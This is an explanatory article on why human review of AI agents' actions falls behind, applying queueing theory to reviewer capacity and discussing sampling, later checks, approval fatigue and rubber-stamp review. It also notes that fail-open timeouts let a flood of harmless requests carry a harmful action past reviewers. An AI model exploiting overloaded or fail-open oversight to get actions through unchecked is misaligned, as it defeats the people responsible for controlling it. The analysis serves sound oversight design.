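# Limits on checking AI actions in real time, and the use of sampling, later checking and advance approval

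## What checking an AI agent's actions in real time involves

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by acting on other systems, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program that generates a chatbot's replies. Checking an agent in real time means judging its actions one by one, early enough for the judgement to make a difference. A person or another program can do the judging, but it takes time, and agents can act faster than their checkers can judge. When that happens, the agents have to wait, some actions go unchecked, or the checks have to become quicker.

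### How a model's output becomes an action

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines it for practical purposes as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can call, such as one that looks up a customer's order or one that cancels it.

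The model by itself produces only text, and the software around it turns that text into events. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, the process is a loop:

1. An application sends the model a task and a list of tools, with the inputs each tool takes.
2. The model returns a structured request, for example the name of the cancel-order tool and an order number.
3. The application reads the request and runs the operation.
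4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model returns another request and the loop repeats, or it returns a final answer and the loop ends.

A check meant to stop an action has to happen between steps 2 and 3. Until the application runs the request, the cancelled order is only a few lines of text, and discarding them does almost no harm. Whoever runs the code controls what happens between those steps. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the customer's application usually receives the request and the result together, too late to block the action.

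Many tool calls change nothing in the world. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agent tools by their direct effect: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent, for instance by sending an email or steering a drone. From here on, "action" means one step by which an agent affects something outside itself, so cancelling an order is an action but looking it up is not. The distinction is usable but a bit fuzzy. When 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, they agreed with an AI classifier 81% of the time.

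Checking an action means judging whether that one action is acceptable. A known weakness of this approach is that a series of steps can each look fine but together do serious harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of agent safety, found that the guarantees of existing runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences.

### A running example

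Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each takes 20 actions an hour. The company wants a person to check every action. One check takes 2 minutes on average, and 10 reviewers are on duty. Three quantities describe the situation:

- **N** is the number of actions per unit of time that need a check. Here N is 50 × 20 = 1,000 actions an hour.
- **T** is the average working time one check takes. Here T is 2 minutes.
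- **c** is the number of checkers working in parallel. Here c is 10.

T excludes the time an action waits for a free reviewer. N includes only the actions that need a check, so the company could lower N, without slowing any agent down, by deciding that some actions don't need their own check. At present, an hour of actions would need 2,000 minutes of review, but the ten reviewers have 600 minutes between them.

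A coding agent almost certainly takes more than 20 actions an hour while it is working steadily. Anthropic reported that the number of actions its coding agent, Claude Code, took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to about 20 within six months of 2025. In the company's autonomy study, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted around 45 seconds. The two figures come from different samples, and the count of actions may include steps that only read files, so they don't give an exact rate.

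### Before, during and after

Dantas and colleagues sort verification by whether it happens before, during or after execution. A later check can prevent less, but it gives the checker more information, because they can see what happened instead of guessing it from a request.

A check before an action can prevent all of the harm. It is called a **blocking check** (programmers also call it synchronous) because the action cannot run until the check finishes. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of cancelling an order. When the model requests the cancellation, the software records that the request needs approval and pauses the run. After a person approves or rejects it, the same run resumes from its saved state, however long the decision took.

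A program can do the blocking too. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example in which a short script runs before Claude Code issues any delete command. If the command contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, the script returns a denial, and Claude Code blocks the command and passes the reason to the model. If the command deletes a single file, the script returns nothing and the usual permission rules apply.

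Vendors differ on how long an agent should wait for a verdict and what should happen if none arrives. In a preview feature of Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, Microsoft lets customers connect an outside security service that receives every proposed tool call, along with the recent conversation and the agent's generated reason for choosing that tool. The service has one second to answer, which is too short for a human reviewer. If no verdict arrives in time, the tool runs unless an administrator has changed the default. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead recommends refusing the action if the review times out.

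A check during an action can prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet. If an agent is deleting 10,000 customer records and a monitor halts it halfway, 5,000 survive. An email sends almost instantly, so stopping the agent at that point prevents only the next email. People do a lot of this checking by hand. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code tend to approve each action beforehand and interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping. Experienced users more often let it run, and they interrupt in about 9% of turns.

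A check after an action can't prevent its immediate effect, but it can lead someone to undo the damage or stop the agent before it repeats the mistake. Checks during and after an action are both called **later checks**, or asynchronous checks, because the action takes effect without waiting for the result. An example is a reviewer reading an agent's sent emails at the end of each hour.

The value of a later check depends on two lengths of time. The **verdict delay** is the time from an action to the verdict on it, which is the waiting time plus T. If an action in the running example waits 10 minutes for a free reviewer and the check takes 2, its verdict delay is 12 minutes. (For a blocking check, the delay starts at the request, and the agent is idle until the verdict.) The **reversibility window** is the time within which someone can still undo an action before doing so becomes harder or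 more expensive. If a bank holds outgoing payments for 30 minutes, a payment's window is 30 minutes, so a verdict after 12 minutes comes soon enough but one after 45 minutes comes too late.

The time in which stepping in can still prevent lasting harm varies widely, even within one task. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a developer can roll a code repository back to an earlier version, while a message the agent sent during the same task stays public. Harm can also grow the longer a problem goes unnoticed. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Closing such a leak stops further exposure but doesn't remove any copies already made.

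Fully irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the company in the running example would have 8 an hour. The estimate deserves some caution because Claude did the classifying and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. A firm whose agents mostly write to customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

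Outsiders have trouble finding out which of these checks a given agent has. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and any means of recovery in 2. They picked the documents by hand and could judge only what developers publish, so the counts are weak evidence about controls that companies keep private.

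### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen wrote that major regulators and AI developers agreed on the need to monitor agents in real time, but that the infrastructure to do it at scale did not yet exist in any mature form. Meanwhile, agents had gained more tools that alter things, they ran for longer, and more of them worked at once.

The best-known figure on tools comes from Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Stein collected 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, measured by downloads of the software packages that contain the tools. One download can lead to thousands of tool calls or to none, and the data may mostly reflect what developers were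 trying out. Action tools make up only 36% of the tools published. The Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting share as 24% in one chart, rather than 27%.

The trend is still clearly upward. Much of the growth came from tools that give an agent control of a whole web browser or computer, where it can take a very wide range of actions. The UK AI Security Institute also found that the number of packages that can execute payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later.

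Evidence on longer runs is more mixed. Anthropic found that the typical Claude Code turn hardly changed in length, but the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An executive at the marketing group Monks later described coding agents that worked for 36 to 48 hours with nobody watching, Digiday reported in *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. In OpenAI's own assessment, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours by October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

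The number of agents has grown as well. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of a human researcher, and a rising share of them ran four or more agents at once, The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. By August, the agents that Anthropic employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The same agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck. The waiting also currently keeps N lower. If it disappeared and nothing else changed, each of those agents could act up to five times as often.

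*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) examines when business customers of the finance company Ramp use AI. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours, which is hard to reconcile with claims that software factories run day and night. Even during working hours, though, agents can act faster than people can check. In the running example, fifty agents take a thousand actions an hour while their supervisors are at their desks.

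A company that wants neither to slow its agents down nor to hire more reviewers has four options. It can speed up each check by having programs do most of the checking. It can check only a sample of the actions. It can check actions after they run. Or it can approve whole classes of action in advance, so that actions in those classes run without individual review.

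## Why checks fall behind: the rate of actions times the time per check

A reviewer who needs 2 minutes per check can finish 30 checks an hour. The reviewer can keep up with 20 actions an hour, but if 40 arrive, 10 go unchecked every hour, however skilled or diligent the reviewer is. The same arithmetic limits how many agent actions a whole team can check in real time. The practical effect depends on whether the agents keep working while they wait for their checks.

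### Deriving the limit

Suppose there is a single checker and N actions arrive per hour. On average one arrives every 1/N hours, so the checker has that long to deal with each. A lone checker therefore keeps up only if

**T ≤ 1/N**

In the running example, the agents take 1,000 actions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. To keep up, a single reviewer would have to read and decide on each request in that time, all day.

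Now put c checkers to work in parallel. Each finishes 1/T checks per hour, so the team finishes c/T. It keeps up only if N is at most c/T, and multiplying both sides by T gives

**N × T ≤ c**

The left-hand side is the **checking load**, the number of reviewers the company would keep fully busy if it checked every action. In the example, the checks take 2,000 minutes of work an hour, which would occupy 33.3 reviewers, but the company has only 10.

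The ten reviewers finish 300 checks an hour. If the agents keep acting without waiting for checks, the backlog grows by 700 actions an hour and reaches 5,600 after an eight-hour day. The reviewers would need 18 hours and 40 minutes to clear that backlog before checking an action that joined the queue at that point. Cutting the average check to 36 seconds or having 34 reviewers on duty would let the reviewers keep up.

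The result comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Queueing theorists call N × T the offered load. Telephone engineers measure it in erlangs, where one erlang is one line in constant use. In these units, the company's agents generate 33.3 erlangs of checking.

Little's law also explains why the load counts busy reviewers. The theorem states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each one spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) discusses the proof Little published in 1961. The law applies to any part of a system, including the reviewers' desks. Actions reach the desks at rate N and each stays for time T, so on average N × T actions are under review, each occupying one reviewer. If N × T is 33.3 and there are only 10 desks, the system has no steady state and the queue keeps growing.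 The textbook chapter *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory* applies the same reasoning to the queue alone, where the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait.

A load exactly equal to c is manageable only if actions arrive at even intervals and every check takes the same time. With any randomness, the queue grows without limit, so in practice the load has to stay below c.

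### The same limit in other fields

People who study robots ran into this limit long before anyone had to supervise language-model agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define "fan-out" as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on the robot's neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it, and on the interaction effort, which is roughly the time the operator spends on it before it can be ignored again:

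**fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) ÷ interaction effort**

An agent in the running example works for 3 minutes between actions, and each action takes a reviewer 2 minutes to check. If the agent stops during the check, one reviewer can handle (2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5 agents (the fan-out), so ten reviewers can handle only 25 of the company's 50 agents.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a similar formula, in which fan-out is the time a robot stays active after a command divided by the time the operator spends interacting with it (the interaction effort). Eight people raced each other through simulated mazes, each with 18 robots and 10 targets to find. On average, they kept 1.5 robots active with the simplest type and 5.1 with a type that could plan a route around obstacles. The controls were identical for every type of robot, so the interaction effort should also be the same if the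 formula is right, and it was about 3 for each. This is a fairly weak test, because Olsen and Wood calculated the effort from the formula itself. They also found that when they made one type of robot five times faster, its fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6. A faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner and so needs its operator sooner, just as a faster agent reaches its next check sooner.

The formula also tends to overestimate how many robots one operator can handle. Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied a related problem, the time that aircraft spend waiting for their operator's attention, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. When they included this time in their simulations, the predicted number of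 aircraft per person dropped by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation rather than because aircraft were queueing. Even in a highly automated system where the operator steps in only for exceptions, the drop was 36%. If reviewers have to work out again what each of 50 agents is trying to do, the 2 minutes in the example should include that time. A company that measures T by watching someone check one familiar agent will probably set it too low.

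Two papers from 2026 restate the inequality for AI output. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) examines software teams that merge code written by agents. It uses G for the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive and H for the rate at which people can meaningfully verify them. G is the same as N, and H is the same as c/T, so G ≤ H is equivalent to N × T ≤ c. In the running example, G is 1,000 an hour and H is 300 an hour.

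Romanchuk and Bondar add an account of what happens when G is too high. In the organisations they have in mind, every decision needs its own sign-off and managers care more about throughput than depth of review. No queue forms, because the reviewers sign faster and rely on signals such as a passed automated test instead of reading the code. Ten reviewers who approve all 1,000 actions have 36 seconds for each, and the inequality holds again because T has shrunk. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G passes some multiple τ of H, review stops working as a basis for decisions. They don't estimate τ and say their argument doesn't need a value for it. That seems right for the modest claim that careful review becomes impossible at some rate. Whether review breaks down suddenly or gradually is an empirical question, and they provide no measurements to settle it.

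*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) covers institutions that anyone can send documents to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito's condition for real review is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. L includes the time to work out what kind of claim a submission makes, judge it and, in some cases, write a reasoned rejection. Similarly, if a reviewer has to explain to an agent why its payment was wrong, the time spent explaining is part of T, the time per check.

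Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured how stable L and C are in the institutions he describes. He also proves that the backlog stays bounded during short bursts, provided the arriving work never runs ahead of capacity by more than a fixed amount. It grows forever only if the long-run average is too high. Suppose the company's agents ran for 7 hours a day and ten reviewers at a time worked in shifts around the clock. The agents would take 7,000 actions, the reviewers could check 7,200, and the queue would clear before the next morning. However, some verdicts would arrive about 16 hours after the action, too late for anything that needs a quick answer.

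Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that "human verification bandwidth" becomes the binding constraint on economic growth, because the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. Their theoretical model covers a whole economy, so it is little help in estimating how many reviewers any one company needs.

### When agents wait for their checks

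Hiring reviewers lets a team finish more checks in an hour, but it doesn't shorten any single check. With 34 reviewers, the company could check all 1,000 actions an hour, but each verdict would still take at least 2 minutes. That delay matters most for blocking checks, which leave the agent idle.

An agent in the example takes an action every 3 minutes when its actions aren't checked, or 20 an hour. A 2-minute check on each action lengthens the cycle to 5 minutes, which cuts the rate to 12 an hour at best. That rate already assumes a reviewer is always available, so hiring more reviewers would not raise it.

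With only 10 reviewers, the agents get much less done. The team can finish 300 checks an hour, so each of the 50 agents can take at most 6 actions an hour. An agent now spends 3 minutes working, 5 waiting in the queue and 2 under review, for a cycle of 10 minutes. By Little's law, at a typical moment 15 agents are working, 25 are queueing and 10 are under review. The queue can't grow any further because waiting agents don't produce new actions. The day therefore ends without a backlog of 5,600 unchecked actions, but the agents have done only 30% of the work they could have done.

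Agents that wait for each check also need fewer reviewers than the original load suggests. If every agent runs at 12 actions an hour, the total is 600 actions an hour, which requires 20 reviewers instead of 33.3. In practice the company would want a few more than 20 because checks don't arrive evenly, but any beyond that would mostly be idle.

A blocking check reduces a fast agent's speed by a larger share than a slow agent's. Suppose each agent worked ten times as fast and needed 18 seconds per action. Unchecked, it would take 200 actions an hour. With a 2-minute check on each action and unlimited reviewers, it would take 26. Even a much faster agent couldn't pass 30, because 30 checks of 2 minutes fill the hour. With ten reviewers for fifty agents, the extra speed makes no difference, because the reviewers can still check only 6 actions per agent each hour.

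An agent could work on another task while a request waits. Several of its requests could then be under review at once, so the limit of 12 an hour would no longer apply to it. The limit of 300 an hour for the whole team would still apply. If the agents keep sending requests faster than that, the queue grows again, but it now contains proposed actions instead of completed ones.

Checking every action is therefore infeasible only at the agents' full speed. Ten people can check every action of fifty agents if the agents slow down to 6 actions an hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agents are for. A company might let a purchasing agent wait 7 minutes for each order, but an agent that has to respond to a cyberattack would be close to useless at that pace.

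Some guidance recommends slowing the system when reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that an organisation set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level, and that the system be required to introduce delays, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers whenever the load exceeds this limit. Delays and pauses lower N, and extra reviewers raise c. The proposal does not change T, which is sensible because *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that sending a tired reviewer more actions can make oversight less safe.

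### Waiting below the limit

A team that stays under the limit won't have a queue that grows forever, but it can still have a very long one. How long depends on **utilisation**, the load divided by the number of checkers, or N × T ÷ c. Take one reviewer, let actions arrive at random moments, and let the checks vary in length around an average of 2 minutes, with many short ones and a few long ones. (Technically, the arrivals form a Poisson process and the check times follow an exponential distribution.) The mean wait is then

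**T × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)**

This gives waits of 2 minutes at 50% utilisation, 18 minutes at 90% and 98 minutes at 98%. The table compares these with the waits for ten reviewers who share a single queue. The waits don't include the check itself.

| Utilisation | One reviewer: actions an hour | One reviewer: mean wait | Ten reviewers: actions an hour | Ten reviewers: mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
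| 50% | 15 | 2 minutes | 150 | 1 second |
| 90% | 27 | 18 minutes | 270 | 1.3 minutes |
| 98% | 29.4 | 98 minutes | 294 | 9.3 minutes |

Raising the rate only slightly, from 27 to 29.4 actions an hour, makes the wait more than five times as long, because a reviewer needs slack to catch up when actions arrive in clusters. Five actions arriving together bring 10 minutes of work. A reviewer who is busy half the time clears the extra work in about 20 minutes. One who is busy 98% of the time has only about a minute to spare each hour, so catching up takes more than eight hours, and another cluster will usually arrive before then.

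The wait also depends on how much check times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the more general Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to people reviewing AI output. It multiplies the wait above by (1 + v) ÷ 2, where v is the variance of the check times divided by the square of their mean. The table's figures for one reviewer correspond to v = 1. If every check took exactly 2 minutes, v would be 0 and the wait at 90% utilisation would fall from 18 minutes to 9. If nine checks in ten took 1 minute and the tenth took 11, the average would still be 2 minutes, but the wait would rise to 29 minutes because every action queued behind a long check would be delayed. A company that knows only its average T can therefore be wrong about its delays by a factor of three.

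Bartolucci and Vivo focus mostly on approved actions that later turn out to be wrong and that the same team has to repair. If one approved action in 20 needs a 20-minute repair, repairs add an average of 1 minute per action. T then rises from 2 minutes to 3, and the load in the running example rises from 33.3 reviewers to 50. Shortening each check by 30 seconds therefore increases the load if the extra mistakes it lets through add more than 30 seconds of repair per action. The model treats the team as a single server, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than any exact number.

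Real agents' waits will be longer or shorter than these formulas predict. If someone launches all fifty agents at nine o'clock, their requests arrive in clumps and the waits get longer. If the agents stop for each check, they send fewer requests as the queue lengthens, and the waits are shorter than in the table.

### Comparing the wait with a deadline

A wait of 18 minutes is harmless for some actions and far too long for others. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, builds that comparison into the design of an agent system. SARC is a framework in which developers attach explicit rules to an agent's actions, and some of those rules send an action to a person for a decision. For c reviewers who share one queue, Besanson uses a standard formula from queueing theory. With N as the number of actions sent to people per unit of time, it can be written as

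**mean wait = P × T ÷ (c − N × T)**

P is the probability that all reviewers are busy when a new action arrives, given by the Erlang C formula. The denominator is the team's spare capacity, measured in reviewers. With ten reviewers and 270 actions an hour, each taking two minutes to check, the load is 9 and the spare capacity is 1. P is then about 67%, and the mean wait is 0.67 × 2 ÷ 1, or 1.3 minutes.

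That is far shorter than the 18-minute wait for a lone reviewer at the same utilisation, because an action in a shared queue goes to whichever reviewer is free first. The company loses this advantage if it assigns each reviewer five agents. It then has ten separate queues, each with an 18-minute wait, even though the same people are doing the same amount of work.

Under Besanson's test, sending an action to a person is structurally too slow if the mean wait exceeds the action's reversibility window. The developer must then make a change, such as adding reviewers or having the software block that kind of action outright. Besanson also suggests tightening the rule so that it triggers earlier. But under the paper's formula, a rule that triggers more often sends more actions to reviewers and lengthens the wait, so this can make the problem worse. A more promising suggestion is to tell the agent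 the rules in advance so that it proposes fewer actions that need review.

In the paper's example, an agent tries to place a purchase order worth €50,000 or more, and the software holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a manager decides. If the manager approves, the order goes out, and if the manager refuses, the agent makes a new plan. If nobody answers in time, the software rejects the order and ends the run.

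Comparing the mean wait with the deadline is a bit too lenient a test. Suppose the company's ten reviewers handle such orders at 98% utilisation. The mean wait is 9.3 minutes, which passes the 10-minute limit, but the reviewer then needs another 2 minutes to decide, so the average verdict arrives after 11.3 minutes. The test should use the whole delay until the verdict. An average also hides the longest waits. If a bank holds payments for 30 minutes and the mean wait is 9.3 minutes, nearly 5% of payments would still wait more than 30 minutes before anyone looked at them, under the same assumptions. For actions that do serious damage, it makes more sense to measure the share of verdicts that come too late.

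The refusal at the end is the most important part of the design. Microsoft's Copilot Studio does the opposite by default and lets the tool run. Besanson argues that letting actions through when no reviewer is available makes human oversight disappear under load. That seems right, and it also means that anyone who wanted to get a harmful action past the reviewers would only have to flood them with harmless ones first.

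Refusing by default also has drawbacks. Suppose the agents move on to other tasks while they wait, so requests keep coming at 1,000 an hour. Ten reviewers can answer 300, and the software refuses the other 700 without review. Agents that try again after a refusal add to the load. Refusing can also be dangerous, for example when an agent asks for permission to shut down a server that is leaking customer data. Besanson has tested the framework in a simulated purchasing task, which can show that the rules work as written but not how quickly real managers answer.

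### If the load keeps growing

The running example has a fixed number of agents, but in a company that keeps adding agents, a team that copes this year may not cope next year. Naito has a theorem about this case. Suppose the load starts below capacity and grows by a fixed percentage g every year, while capacity grows by a fixed amount, as it does when an institution hires the same number of reviewers annually. Then the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start and however many reviewers the institution hires each year.

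The proof compares the logarithms of load and capacity over time. The logarithm of load rises in a straight line. The logarithm of capacity starts higher but follows a curve that keeps flattening, because each new batch of reviewers is a smaller fraction of the total. The line therefore crosses the curve exactly once.

If s is capacity divided by load at the start, and there is no further hiring, the crossing comes after

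**ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g)** years

The time left before the checking load exceeds capacity grows only with the logarithm of the slack, so adding slack gains little time. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays that point by 2.6 years, whatever the size of the team. Permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time that remains.

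Suppose the company in the running example hired 40 reviewers, 20% more than its load of 33.3 requires. If the load grew 30% a year, the reviewers would fall behind after about 8 months. Hiring eight more every year would delay that to just under two years. Starting with 80 reviewers and hiring no more would delay it to 3.3 years.

All of these numbers depend on the growth rate, and 30% is only an illustration. For his simulation, Naito assumed that the number of submissions grows by 10% to 27% a year and the time per submission by 10% to 40%, though he says there is no direct evidence for the second range. Under these assumptions, an institution that relies on hiring and training alone typically falls behind in year 5. If the load doubled every year, doubling capacity would delay falling behind by exactly one year.

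The theorem's assumptions also may not fit a company that runs its own agents. Naito limits his argument to institutions that can't control how much work arrives, such as a patent office, which can't control how many people apply. A company decides how many agents it runs. If it can't check the work of 65 agents, it can stay at 50. It may not want to while competitors are adding agents, but no mathematical limit forces it to add more.

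The theorem's strength depends mainly on the claim that capacity grows by a fixed amount. Naito also considers the case where capacity grows at a compound rate, h, and finds that the load overtakes it only if the load's own growth rate, g, is greater than h. Human reviewers could keep up only if the workforce grew as fast as the machines' output, which no institution could sustain for long. With automated checkers, however, a company can start another checker whenever it starts another agent. Checking capacity can then grow at the same rate as the load, with h equal to g, and a team that keeps up today will continue to keep up for as long as the company can pay for the computing.

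Naito answers that AI verification must itself be verified. He argues that if a person is accountable for the result, approval based on an unverified checker certifies something nobody has reviewed. Catalini and colleagues add that AI systems may share blind spots, so the checker misses what the agent misses. These are serious objections, but they concern the quality of the checks, which the growth theorem can't establish. A company can also verify a checker without repeating all its work, by estimating its error rate from a sample of its verdicts. The sample needn't double when the number of actions doubles.

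The theorem still applies to the actions that automated checkers pass on to people. Suppose the checkers settle 98% of actions in the running example and escalate the remaining 20 an hour. The human load drops from 33.3 reviewers to 0.67. Ten reviewers would then have enough capacity for about ten years if the number of actions grew 30% a year, or just under four years if it doubled every year. For the human load to stay flat, the share of actions that reach a person has to fall as fast as the total number of actions rises.

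## What happens to human review when time per action shrinks

The ten reviewers can keep up with 1,000 actions an hour by cutting each check from 2 minutes to 36 seconds. They will probably miss more of the harmful actions, but this won't be visible in the log, which will still contain a name, a time and an approval for every action.

Romanchuk and Bondar call the result "ritual review". The reviewer still approves or rejects each action, but the decision no longer depends on understanding the action. An approval looks the same in the log whether the reviewer read carefully or only glanced, so an auditor can't tell which happened. Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated tests can make the problem worse, because hurried reviewers then have more passed tests to rely on.

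Managers may not notice for a long time that hurried reviewers are missing more errors, because they learn only about the errors that somebody catches. In Naito's formula, if a share p of V items is harmful and reviewers detect a share d of those, the institution sees V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour, 10 of them harmful. Reviewers who catch 90% of the harmful actions reject 9 and let 1 through. If haste cuts their detection rate to 15%, they reject 1.5 an hour on average and let 8.5 through. Rejections in the log fall by more than 80%, so the agents appear to have improved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any failure exposes it.

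### One dangerous command among routine ones

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous) checks each action in place of the user. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier does this better than people do.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The real command remained harmless.

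The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). The classifier caught 800 that a tester had approved and missed only 6 that a tester had stopped. Both missed 110. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised detection only to 89.6%.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The reviewer in the running example, who does 30 checks an hour, would reach 50 in an hour and 40 minutes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between groups of people, not a measure of how individuals changed as they tired. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of the testers who saw the command early missed it.

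These numbers warrant caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so approving a bad command had no consequences for them, and a developer guarding a real project might read more closely. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped, which matters because a useless checker that refused everything would still catch 100% of dangerous commands. The study is strong evidence that people miss a dangerous command in a stream of routine ones, but weaker evidence about which checker is better overall.

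Anthropic's figures from real use show a similar pattern. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. The plan rejections show that users can say no to an agent when they have something substantial to disagree with. The two rates aren't fully comparable, though, since users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, even if they see no danger in it.

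Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But most users chose their own mode, and a model graded the sessions, which weren't a random sample.

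### Habits at work

Even developers who carefully review their agents' code often seem to approve some actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, in which 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write and 67% among the rest, a gap too small to count as a real difference. Careful code review doesn't make up for careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

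Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more problems and face more prompts. Some 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-written code, and only 20% log or audit what their agents do. These figures are self-reported and come from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Approving without a close look can also be sensible, as with routine internet access.

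In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the changes sat longer in a queue.

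This could mean that the agents' code got better, which would lead reviewers to approve more of it and find less to comment on. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule this out, but they think habituation fits better. They point out that reviewers' experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Still, even in the latest reviews, reviewers rejected or held back more than half of the agents' changes.

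### Fatigue and misplaced trust

People can answer so many permission prompts that they stop reading them, which is usually called "approval fatigue". Both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity treat it as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it to decades of research on automation, including work on **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue but won't necessarily reduce automation bias, which can affect decisions even before fatigue sets in.

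One possible reason is that people who delegate a task are thinking about finishing it. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how attackers can deceive people through their own agents, says the user's main question shifts from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?". Someone who receives an unexpected email may suspect a scam, but an agent's request arrives as part of work the user started.

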